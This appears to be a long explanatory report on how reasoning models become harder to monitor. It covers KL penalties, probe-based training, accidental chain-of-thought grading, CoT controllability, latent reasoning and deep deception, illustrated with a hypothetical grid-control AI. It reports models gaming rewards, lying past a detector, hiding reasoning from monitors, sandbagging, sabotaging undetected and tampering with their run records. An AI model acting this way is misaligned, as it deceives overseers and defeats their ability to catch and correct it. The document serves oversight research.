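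A routine training setting may also make a model's reasoning harder to read. Developers often add a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward when a model's writing drifts too far from that of an earlier version. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of AISI, told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit these, but the models learned to do so anyway during reinforcement learning. The model trained with a KL penalty gave reasoning that didn't match its output, while the one trained without it reasoned openly about the exploit. Two runs are thin evidence, but there is a plausible explanation. The earlier version would rarely write "I'll exploit this after all", so the penalty lowers the reward for writing that sentence, and the model can keep the exploit and lose less reward by leaving the sentence out.

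### Training with a lie detector

Probes read activations instead of text, so they might seem to avoid these problems. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied what happens when developers use a probe to help train a model.

Researchers created about 65,000 examples in which an assistant can tell the truth or lie. In one, the assistant's instructions mention that an app recommended unsuitable content to underage users on 1 September, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. They trained a probe on 5% of the examples, using correct labels, and then used it to help label the rest. These labels imitated reviewers who prefer a pleasing lie to the truth unless the probe exposes it. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1.

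If a model lies without knowing which lies the probe will catch, and the probe catches a share *t* of them, the average lie earns

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

On average, a lie earns more than the 1 point for the truth only when the probe catches less than a third of lies. Yet when Llama 3.1 8B was trained by reinforcement learning on its own answers, it became overwhelmingly deceptive even with probes that caught up to about 70% of lies. It must have learned which kinds of lie the probe misses. The model ended up lying in 93% of its responses with a probe that caught 57% of lies, and in 8% with one that caught 95%.

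The outcome depended on three things, including the probe's accuracy and how freely the model could experiment. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a model learns from a fixed set of paired answers instead of trying out its own. Models trained this way lied less than 25% of the time with realistic probes, probably because they couldn't vary a lie and see which version passed.

The third was the KL penalty. With a probe that caught around 70% of lies, a strong penalty kept the model honest, while a weak one let it tell undetected lies in about 90% of responses. At the weakest setting, every response followed the same formula about caution and initial reports, which happened to fool the probe. The penalty helped here because it kept the model's answers close to those of an earlier, honest version. In AISI's experiment, it may have preserved a respectable style of reasoning while the behaviour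 changed.

These results don't give developers a safe method. When the probe was very accurate, the model was honest partly because so few lies got through that the reward model, which learned to imitate the labels, didn't learn the exceptions. Cundy and Gleave expect larger reward models to learn from fewer exceptions, though probes also tend to be more accurate on larger models. They add that developers of reasoning models now use ever weaker KL penalties. Their probe was also unusually well protected because it read the original model's activations, so the model in training could affect its reading only by changing its words. If a probe read the trained model's own activations, training could also lower the reading by changing those activations.

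Cundy and Gleave recommend using such detectors only if they catch more than 90% of lies, and only with fixed answers and a strong KL penalty. They also recommend checking the result with a monitor that wasn't used in training. Zhou and Tao give another reason to use a separate monitor. They found that a monitor's scores can fall to almost zero during training while the model keeps cheating.

### Keeping a monitor out of training

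A *held-out monitor* is one whose verdicts are never used to train the model it checks. In an April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described how it tries to keep its monitors held out. When a monitor finds a problem, researchers build a small, separate test that recreates it. They try remedies on that test, using training data from a third source unlike either the test or the situation in which the monitor found the problem. The monitor can then give independent evidence about whether the remedy worked.

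Anthropic also measured how much feedback helps a model evade monitoring. The monitoring it uses during training caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough to rate them as severe. Researchers then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught to make the hacks less noticeable. With one attempt and no feedback, the model reduced detection by 1% to 60%, but every hack still counted as severe. When it could make up to 50 attempts and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold for severe. A model trained against a monitor gets far more than 50 attempts. Anthropic considers the repeated attempts unrealistic for its own models because it doesn't train against this monitor.

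A monitor that is kept out of training still affects it if anyone acts on the monitor's findings. Suppose a developer tries ten remedies for a problem and keeps the one that produces the fewest alarms. That remedy may be the one that best taught the model to avoid alarms. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitors influence training indirectly, and says it looks for the root cause of subtler problems before trying to fix them.

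When Mythos Preview proved prone to destructive actions in early use, researchers added training tasks that rewarded the model only for avoiding such actions, not for finishing the job. A reward for finishing would have favoured a model that took the same actions more discreetly. In Kaufmann's terms, the researchers removed the conflict between rewards by dropping one of them.

Keeping a monitor out of training has a drawback, because the monitor may be the developer's best source of information about the behaviour that needs correcting. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively argues that developers should be more open to training on imperfect measures of good behaviour, while granting that this partly optimises for hidden misbehaviour. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* notes that ordinary training already contains many such measures, and argues that developers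 should use some and keep others in reserve. The selection example supports a version of this. Training against a weak detector does little harm if a strong one with different blind spots is kept out of training, and a developer with only one good detector should save it for the final decision.

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that companies prefer, all else equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice". It also asks them to publish evaluations of how well people can monitor their models.

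### Reasoning that developers graded by accident

Even developers who mean to leave reasoning unsupervised have repeatedly failed to do so. In the same April report, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the programs that calculate rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved office work, operating computers through their screens, and some science and engineering tasks. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

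Anthropic later found more leaks. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) quotes the company's August estimates of the share of training episodes affected: 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. These are minimum figures, because Anthropic several times believed it had removed almost every leak and then found another. Webull reports that new controls aim to bring the share below 0.1%.

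The leaks may have made Mythos Preview harder to monitor. In a test where a model tries to complete a secret side task without giving it away, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of the runs with long reasoning, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. According to Zvi, Anthropic now believes the exposure substantially harmed its monitorability, although it sees no evidence that the model's reasoning became less faithful.

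Redwood Research argues that Anthropic could have caught the original error in a few hours by inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward programs received. If 8% of episodes were affected, 100 samples would miss the problem only about once in 4,000 tries. If only 0.2% were affected, they would miss it about 82% of the time, so small leaks need an automated check. Redwood Research suggests altering only the chain of thought in finished episodes and seeing whether the reward changes.

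OpenAI built a system to detect when graders had accidentally read a model's chain of thought during training. It found that this had happened during some of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It saw no clear sign that this had made the models' reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI shared the evidence with outside researchers before publishing, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concludes that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the discovery would otherwise have caused.

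The grading may still have suppressed rare thoughts. The faulty grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes. If the model mentioned wanting power in one in a thousand of those, and the grader marked it down each time, about 15 in every million training episodes would have taught the model not to mention it. The training was so large that even this might be enough, and the general monitorability score could stay the same because the rest of the reasoning wouldn't change. The reviewer estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the grading suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or something similarly worrying.

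A model can also pick up habits from earlier models. Anthropic starts training its models partly on transcripts from earlier ones, which learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. OpenAI also sometimes trains on its older models' outputs. Redwood Research thinks that inheritance and spillover could plausibly matter more than the accidental grading, so a developer that ends all accidental grading may still have models that leave things out of their reasoning.

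A grid operator can't detect any of this by reading the chain of thought, because reasoning that training has cleaned up looks the same as reasoning that was always clean. The operator would need the developer's records of how it trained the model and its predecessors, and the developers themselves didn't know about these errors until they looked for them.

### Rewarding reasoning that explains the answer

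All these precautions try to keep pressure off the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues tried adding a different pressure, by rewarding a model when its reasoning helps to predict its output. They use *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the reasoning, *O* the output and *Y* the property that a monitor is looking for, such as whether a program cheats its tests. Then

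I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The left side is everything the reasoning reveals about the output beyond what the prompt already does. The first term on the right is the part that concerns the property, and the second is the rest. The first term limits what a monitor can gain. If δ is the improvement in an ideal monitor's accuracy from reading the reasoning as well as the prompt, then

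δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

With 0.005 units of information about cheating in the reasoning, for example, even an ideal monitor could gain at most 10 percentage points.

Developers can't reward the first term without knowing which outputs cheat, so Anwar and colleagues reward the whole left side, which needs no labels. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem. The reward for an attempt rises with

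log p(answer | its own reasoning) − log (average of p(answer | reasoning) over all 16 attempts)

In the flawed mathematics task, a cheating model might answer −7 with a probability of 0.9 whatever it has written. Both terms are then log 0.9, and the difference is zero. If an honest attempt gives the answer 42 a probability of 0.8, and the average over all 16 attempts is 0.2, the difference is log 4, or about 1.4. The model therefore gains when its answers depend on its reasoning. A weakness of the formula is that it also gives no reward when all 16 attempts honestly reach the same answer.

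The researchers added this reward while still penalising the model for reasoning that looked suspicious, the condition that had produced the worst obfuscation. The model stopped cheating on the coding task, never started on the mathematics task, and cheated much less on the Lean task. On the coding and mathematics tasks, the monitor ended up about as accurate as when the researchers directly rewarded reasoning that led it to the right verdict, which requires the correct labels. On the Lean task, the score for how completely the reasoning explained the answer rose from about 1.0 to about 2.5.

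A model could try to exploit the reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. To test this, the researchers trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on difficult science questions. With a prompt stating that the evaluator liked predictable answers, 55% of its chains of thought contained the answer at least twice, compared with 4% under an ordinary prompt. Repeating the answer gained the model little, because the formula rewards an answer only to the extent that the reasoning in the other attempts doesn't also predict it. A judge found deliberate attempts to game the reward in about 1% of cases. The method may reduce accuracy, since with the ordinary prompt the model answered 82% of the questions correctly, against 91% for a model trained on correctness alone. There was no such gap with the prompts that described the grading.

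Anwar and colleagues' result weakens the claim that any training pressure on reasoning must make it less readable. But the result doesn't guarantee that a monitor will learn what it needs to know, because the added information may all be in the second term. The grid AI could explain its voltage choices so fully that a reader could predict thousands of lines of code, yet reveal nothing about whether it will keep its access after the handover.

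The mathematics also assumes that the property in question belongs to the output, such as whether a program keeps a port open. The AI's motive for keeping it open belongs to the process that wrote the program, and Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their analysis extends to properties of that process.

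## Do more capable models become harder to monitor?

A model's reasoning could become less informative even if developers fixed every error of that kind, so that no grader ever evaluated it. OpenAI has tried to keep supervision away from the chain of thought since o1-preview, its first reasoning model. It also hid the text from users, mainly to avoid pressure to start supervising it. Yet in September 2026 Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

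He gives three causes. Models now do much of their thinking while they talk to people, work with other AIs and use tools, and developers have to supervise many of those exchanges. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

When agents do some of their thinking in messages to each other, it is hard for a developer to decide whether to penalise those messages. Suppose one copy of the grid AI writes to another, "Leave the port out of the summary for the reviewers." This message is part of how the copies work out what to do, but it is also an instruction to mislead people, which training ought to discourage. Penalising such messages may teach the copies to stop sending them without giving up the plan, while ignoring them leaves agents free to conspire. An agent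 working alone would have had the same thought in its private reasoning, where OpenAI's rule against supervision would have kept it from being penalised.

Two other developments make monitoring harder. Models increasingly recognise when people are testing or watching them, which makes tests of monitoring less reliable. Developers have also begun to explore networks designed to do more of their reasoning in activations rather than in text.

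### How well can models control what they write?

To hide a plan from a monitor, a model has to use certain thoughts without writing them down. Testing this directly would require a model with a bad goal of its own, so Tomek Korbak and three colleagues at OpenAI ran a simpler test in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026). They measured how well models follow instructions about their reasoning. Their test, CoT-Control, contains more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction such as to avoid certain relevant words, write only in lower case or add a given word to every sentence of the reasoning. A model's *CoT controllability* is the share of its chains of thought that comply.

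Among the 13 reasoning models tested, the frontier models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models usually understood the instruction, and often remarked in their reasoning that they were breaking it, but continued anyway. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores only slightly. An automated search for better prompts helped with the instructions used in the search, but much less with new ones, such as writing without spaces.

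Larger models had more control, but all models had less when they reasoned for longer. This decline may be partly because longer reasoning gives a model more chances to slip. If a model has a 5% chance of slipping in each thousand words, it will get through 30,000 words without a slip only about 21% of the time. Small improvements therefore matter, since lowering that chance to 1% raises the success rate to about 74%.

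Being able to write in lower case doesn't show that a model can conceal a motive. Avoiding relevant words is closer to concealment, because the grid AI would have to think about its reviewers without mentioning them. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks might overestimate or underestimate the ability that matters, and they recommend using the test as an early warning. In March they concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time.

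Results for other companies' models were less reassuring. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reported in October that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controlled its reasoning better than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because CoT-Control did not exist yet. Gemini models in general, including weaker ones, also had more control than OpenAI's. Controllability therefore seems to depend on how a company trains its models as well as how capable they are, so a customer can't assume that one developer's results apply to another's product.

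### Why better prediction means less writing

In November 2026 OpenAI published a study of what drives controllability and no-CoT capability at each stage of a model's development. For pretraining, the researchers looked at *perplexity*, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

Here *n* is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/10, its perplexity is 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Better models have lower perplexity.

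The study found that lower perplexity improves reasoning without a chain of thought. This makes sense, because text often states a result without showing the work. To predict what follows "37 × 48 =", a network has to produce 1776 without writing out the multiplication. The same is true of a detective story that names the murderer, or a repair manual that goes straight from a symptom to its cause. The better a network predicts such passages, the more of the missing reasoning it must do in its activations.

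Developers generally want lower perplexity, so this loss of readability comes with ordinary progress. Outside OpenAI, draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiled evidence that the perplexity of base models correlates strongly with what models built on them can do without writing out their reasoning. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and larger, so the correlation alone can't isolate the cause. But even if perplexity plays a smaller role, that would not help the grid operator much if all these things keep improving together.

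OpenAI's researchers also found that some architectural changes improve silent reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. The reinforcement learning result is surprising because, in the CoT-Control results from March, a small open model called OLMo-3-7B lost more than nine-tenths of its controllability during reinforcement learning. The content of the training may explain the difference. OLMo-3-7B was trained only on mathematics in that stage, where following an instruction about style earns no reward, while commercial models are also trained to follow complicated instructions and work with other agents. In the two large runs OpenAI examined for *Monitoring Monitorability*, reinforcement learning left monitorability itself roughly unchanged.

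A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and a model that can leave a topic out of its reasoning on request may never do so unasked. OpenAI calls measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. They matter because they show how much a monitor relies on what the model usually does rather than on what it is unable to do.

### What Britain's AI Security Institute measured

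Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had warned in *Loss of Oversight* in May 2026 that such changes were likely. They interviewed experts, reviewed the literature and did their own analysis to map how auditing, monitoring and investigation might each deteriorate. In a personal comment on the report, Taylor described current oversight as "pretty decent" but suggested that overseers might be playing on "easy-mode". He expected most of the trouble to come from general capability, as models get better at subverting oversight, understand their own situation better, and take on work that people find harder to follow.

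AISI then began tracking these properties in its pre-release tests of models. In December 2026, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

The largest change was in mathematics without written work. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings. The best earlier model tested managed about 6 minutes. These times estimate how hard the problems are, not how long the model took.

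An independent estimate is similar. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon without written reasoning between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, which left too few failures to locate its limit. The same researchers, using data up to April 2026, had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

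Astra also did much better outside mathematics, on tasks that need many steps in sequence and on Sally-Anne problems, which psychologists devised to test whether children understand false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. An AI hiding a routine from reviewers would need to keep track of false beliefs in much the same way, and Astra can do at least simple versions of this without writing anything.

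More capable models still need written reasoning as working memory for elaborate plots, but the text may contain much less of the plot. Suppose hiding the routine would take an engineer eight hours of thought. A model that can manage only 6 minutes' worth at a time would have to write down about 80 intermediate results. A model that can manage 40 minutes' worth would need about 12, and some of them could be as uninformative as "use the second design". This comparison somewhat overstates the danger, because longer steps may fail more often. If the model succeeds at each 40-minute step only half the time, it would get all 12 right about once in 4,000 attempts, so in practice it would have to take smaller steps or check some of its work in writing.

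AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. The grid rewrite would produce far more reasoning than that, which gives its operator some protection. The models in this test were explicitly told to omit content, and AISI gives no figure for how often models do so in ordinary use.

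Tests are becoming harder to interpret. In one pre-release evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In OpenAI's tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned that a monitor was watching. A model that considers whether it is in a test hasn't necessarily concluded that it is, and a careful agent might ask the same question during real work. But shorter reasoning directly weakens monitoring, because monitors generally do better when models write more. Even if a monitor performs well on agents that don't expect to be monitored, the grid operator can't assume it will do as well on an AI that does.

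Recent models have also become better at escaping a simulated test environment when the monitor sees only their actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was the first to report that Astra was harder to monitor. The model's system card describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, The Stack reported at the release. Monitors that could see the full record did significantly worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths. Comparing outputs of the same length matters because a model that writes less gives monitors less to read.

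In the system card, OpenAI says that Astra controls its reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When researchers pushed Astra to evade their monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. They saw no evidence that it hid messages in the wording of its reasoning. OpenAI responded by monitoring all outside use of Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power.

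The argument was mostly about the cause. The Information had reported that Astra uses *recurrent depth*, also called a looped transformer, in which the network passes its activations through some of the same layers several times before it writes a token. A 100-layer network that runs 60 of its layers four times can take 40 + 240 = 280 steps in sequence instead of 100. Part of the reasoning, called *latent reasoning*, then never appears in natural language (Fortune, 2026). This alarmed safety researchers because a developer could keep adding loops.

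Pachocki and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said that OpenAI had limited its use of the looped design. A limit matters because a network with a small, fixed number of loops behaves much like an ordinary one with more layers, and still has to write out intermediate steps if a task needs more than the loops allow. Without a limit, the network could work through any number of steps internally and write only its conclusion. Outsiders can't judge how reassuring OpenAI's reply is unless they know how many loops Astra uses.

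*Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI attributes the decline to greater capability, not to the architecture or to training pressure on the chain of thought. Training pressure can have this effect. Cheng quotes Google's analysis of a small training run that put pressure on a model's written thoughts, during which the share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. But capability and architecture may not be separate explanations. OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve silent reasoning, and if looping is part of what made Astra more capable, both explanations could be true. A fair test would compare a looped and an ordinary network with the same perplexity.

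The essay praises OpenAI's openness but argues that the company understates how much monitorability it has lost. Korbak, who worked at OpenAI at the time, was also worried, and wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring is a core part of the company's safety strategy and has "no good substitute now".

OpenAI's main answer is that Astra is better behaved. The system card treats the model's own alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer, and Pachocki considers Astra significantly better aligned than Sol. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) presents the situation as a contest between models getting safer and models getting harder to monitor. But people use monitoring to find out whether models are getting safer. Suppose Sol seriously misbehaved in 100 out of a million tasks and the monitor caught 80 of these cases. If Astra misbehaved just as often but the monitor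 caught only 40, OpenAI's records would show half as much misbehaviour. Pachocki himself thinks the ability to check whether alignment methods work is arguably more important than the methods.

There is also evidence that Astra's reasoning remains useful for monitoring. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to alter the records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of OpenAI's internal work, but that their reasoning was transparent when they did. METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

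### Can training restore readability?

Pachocki doesn't regard the decline as irreversible. He hopes OpenAI can learn how its training objectives interact with the ways a model uses computing time. He also wants to train monitors with direct access to a network's internals as well as its text.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) makes a more concrete proposal, which is to add a final stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. Bakker and Anwar had earlier used a similar reward to prevent obfuscation, and here they tried to repair existing damage. They applied the extra stage to three models that earlier training had made less monitorable. One had been trained to write more briefly, one against a monitor, and one on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three. The extra stage also helped monitors and probes predict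 unsafe responses from models without such damage.

This is good news about propensity, because it suggests that developers can get a model to write more of what it is thinking. But it doesn't take away the model's ability to reason silently. After such training, Astra might explain its answers more fully, but it could presumably still solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning when it had a reason to. The operator would be relying on the model's habit of explaining itself, which is worth having but gives less protection against an AI that has something to hide.

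### What developers have to report

Pachocki co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which in 2025 asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Some developers have since reported on monitorability. In March 2026, OpenAI committed to publishing controllability alongside monitorability in the system cards of its frontier models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. In April, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets behind OpenAI's monitorability tests, along with the scoring code, so that others can run the tests. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its earlier models. The Frontier Model Forum wants the industry to agree on standard tests for the clarity, coherence and faithfulness of a model's reasoning.

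Companies still choose which results to publish. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much a monitor detects, and how much reading the reasoning helps the monitor. It also asks developers to give outsiders access to the chain of thought. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none discloses all four indicators.

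The Astra dispute prompted calls for information about causes as well as results. Redwood Research (2026) wants companies to report regularly, with outside verification, how far their architectures allow models to reason in activations or communicate through them. Agents that communicated this way would no longer need to send the messages that currently let a monitor see what the group is planning. Draganover asks every leading laboratory to publish, as OpenAI has done, how the perplexity of its base models relates to their ability to reason silently. A developer could then estimate how much a new model will be able to do without writing out its reasoning, before paying for the later stages of training.

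The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers send the AI Office, the European Commission's body for supervising such models, the evaluation that the 2025 paper requested. The regulator can then follow the decline from one model to the next, but this helps the grid operator only if the regulator or the developer passes the results on.

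Others want governments to go further. In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, recommends in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that governments prepare ways to verify compliance now, in case they later adopt domestic or international rules. A limit on latent reasoning would be hard to enforce without such preparation, because a looped network and an ordinary one can produce text that looks the same. Inspectors would need access to the network itself, or to trustworthy records of how the developer built it. IAPS also wants outside researchers to work on monitoring the next generation of architectures, in case efforts to keep the present ones fail.

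## Is a clean inspection enough to trust a plan nobody understands?

Suppose everything has gone well for the grid operator. The developer kept its monitors out of training, and the AI writes out most of its reasoning. Inspectors have read that reasoning, run probes on the activations and found nothing wrong. The argument for switching over the substations would then go like this:

1. The inspection covered all the cognition that shaped the plan.
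2. If the AI meant to deceive the operator or had an unsanctioned subgoal, that cognition would show it.
3. The inspectors would recognise the signs.
4. They found none.
5. So the AI doesn't mean to deceive the operator and has no unsanctioned subgoal.
6. The AI is competent at this work, and it counts as harm whatever the operator would count as harm.
7. So the plan is safe to carry out.

The argument for trusting the plan has five premises: full coverage, visible intent, recognition, competence and a shared idea of harm. If all five are true, only bad luck could make the plan go wrong, and none of them requires anyone to understand eleven million lines of code. But if the operator thinks each premise has a 90% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is only 59%. This is the chance that the inspection justifies the operator's confidence,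 not the chance that the plan is safe, because an AI that nobody could inspect might still be well behaved.

### What counts as the AI's cognition?

Inspectors can only examine thinking that has already happened. The grid AI will make many of its decisions during the switchover, so the operator would have to keep inspecting throughout.

Some of the relevant thinking may also happen outside the model. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that whole systems act in the world, and that an explanation of one model may not explain the system around it. Some of the model's activations may only point to a process elsewhere, such as in a file of notes or another agent.

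The AI might even build another AI. In a footnote to *Deep Deceptiveness*, Soares imagines an AI that finds a task too hard and writes a second AI to do it, without copying over the parts of itself that suppress deception. A detector might not flag the omission, because it isn't a deceptive act. The grid software could easily include a network that the AI trained to forecast demand, and a clean inspection of the AI would reveal little about that network.

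Coverage is the assumption the operator can do the most about. The operator can require a list of every model involved, refuse uninspected components, and record everything the agents send one another. These measures take money and discipline but don't require a scientific breakthrough.

### Can an AI deceive people without thinking about deception?

Soares's essay challenges the assumption that harmful intent would show up in an inspection. He imagines an AI that is designing a microbe with a diamond-like shell and sends instructions for experiments to a human-run biology lab. Its developers have trained it not to deceive, and it has formed an internal mechanism that cuts off any thought leading toward deception.

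1. The AI prepares an unusually long batch of instructions and considers what could go wrong. Long batches have led to delays before. Extrapolating from these, it estimates a more than 1% chance that this batch will tie up the laboratory for 200 years.
2. The delays really happen because people read long batches before deciding whether to run them. The AI doesn't realise this, because it has no memory of the batches they rejected and because the mechanism blocks thoughts about getting past review.
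3. It studies the delays as a statistical pattern. They increase with the length and novelty of the instructions, and they correlate with the style of the operators' questions that day. Its next thoughts come too close to deception, and the mechanism cuts them off.
4. Another process in the AI notices that this work has stalled and treats the problem like any other fault. It tries a method that has worked in other fields, which is to translate the problem into an abstract network of points and weighted connections.
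5. In this network, some of the points stand for the operators, and the weights represent how carefully they tend to check the AI's output. The AI searches for a solution as it would in a strategy game. The answer is to wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen short requests before the long one.

The AI has found a way past its reviewers without having a thought that the mechanism flags as deceptive. The developers could extend the mechanism to abstract networks, but this might make the AI worse at strategy games and routing network traffic. Later in the story, the AI translates its solution back into laboratory terms, finds that it makes perfect sense, and starts investigating why it couldn't think of the solution directly.

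Soares calls the story fanciful and unlikely. He argues more generally that it is a fact about the world that deceiving the operators is useful, and a capable AI is good at discovering and exploiting useful facts. An AI with different habits of thought wouldn't fail in exactly this way, but he expects it would have some other weakness. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, a follow-up by another writer, describes the result as misleading someone without ever thinking "How do I go about deceiving this person?"

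Something similar could happen on the grid. Suppose modules with remote connections take three weeks longer to approve because the operator's security team examines them. The AI, reasoning only about deadlines, treats this as a scheduling problem and avoids the delay by spreading one connection over thirty small updates.

Soares sees at least two possible solutions. Developers could build an AI whose goals aren't served by deception, so that it can evaluate whether to deceive people and correctly decide against it. Or they could make sure the AI never combines its thoughts in a way that exploits the usefulness of deception. He thinks this would take a far deeper understanding of the AI's mind than most people expect, and probably a large staff to review each new combination of ideas.

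Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that the example was bound to fail because its AI applies all its intelligence to the microbe and none to being honest, so it treats honesty as an obstacle. An AI that also wanted to be honest, and endorsed that desire on reflection, would look for ways its plans might mislead people and be glad to fix them. Byrnes doesn't know how to produce such a desire reliably. Punishing deception might produce it, but might instead teach the AI to avoid getting caught.

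Another reader compared an honest AI to a business run by people with firm principles. In the comparison, someone proposes turning a shady scheme into a path through an abstract network, having a computer find the path, and hiring contractors to carry out the steps. A colleague objects that this is just a way around the rules and asks what the steps would accomplish together. One response was that an AI must already have honesty as a goal if it uses its full intelligence to ask this question however the problem is framed, and that nobody knows how to give an AI a goal that robustly.

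Mark Xu of ARC told Soares that people who want honest AI mostly hope to train it to report its own thinking, not just to penalise deception. He also asked why the AI wouldn't find a more mundane workaround first. Soares agreed this was a fair question, but argued that shallow training in honest reporting would fail in a similar way, because an AI can understand its own thoughts without caring about reporting them.

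The story should worry developers who train against deceptive thoughts much more than an operator with a held-out monitor. The AI reasons through the abstract network because training has blocked the direct route. Without that training, it would probably have thought "the humans are reviewing long batches", and an inspector could have read what it thought next. An AI that never connects the delays with people is a harder case. An inspector might still wonder why it wants to send a dozen short requests before a long one, but looking for odd steps in a plan takes more knowledge of the work than searching for bad intentions.

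Byrnes's reply also suggests that if an honest AI checks its own plans for misleading effects, inspectors could look for that checking as well as for deceit. The grid AI might write, "The security team will want to see this connection, so I'll put it at the top of the report." An AI could write this for show, but inspectors can check whether the connection is at the top of the report.

### Would inspectors recognise an unfamiliar idea?

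The grid software uses control methods that no engineer has seen, so the AI may well think with concepts that engineers lack. Suppose one of these is a condition of the network that the AI calls "slack", and the AI writes, "Move the slack north before handover." An inspector who doesn't know what slack is can't tell whether this is a sensible precaution against blackouts or the step that preserves the AI's access.

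*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the problem using two sets of concepts, those a machine understands and those people understand. People could learn some of the machine's extra concepts with effort and good teaching. The paper uses the term *alien concepts* only for those that affect what the machine does but that people could never grasp.

Evidence from chess suggests that people can learn some machine concepts. Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, for concepts human players don't have, then taught some of them to four top grandmasters. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, call these concepts "alien, but learnable" and argue that people need to invent new words for machine concepts. They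 also warn that researchers are biased towards seeing human-like properties in models. An inspector with that bias might decide that slack means "spare capacity" and stop worrying about it.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the grandmasters had more trouble when a concept conflicted heavily with accepted ideas of good play. Engineers might likewise struggle to accept that the grid is safest in a condition that they were taught is dangerous. Chess is also unusually easy to teach, because the rules are short and a student can try out an idea without risking a blackout.

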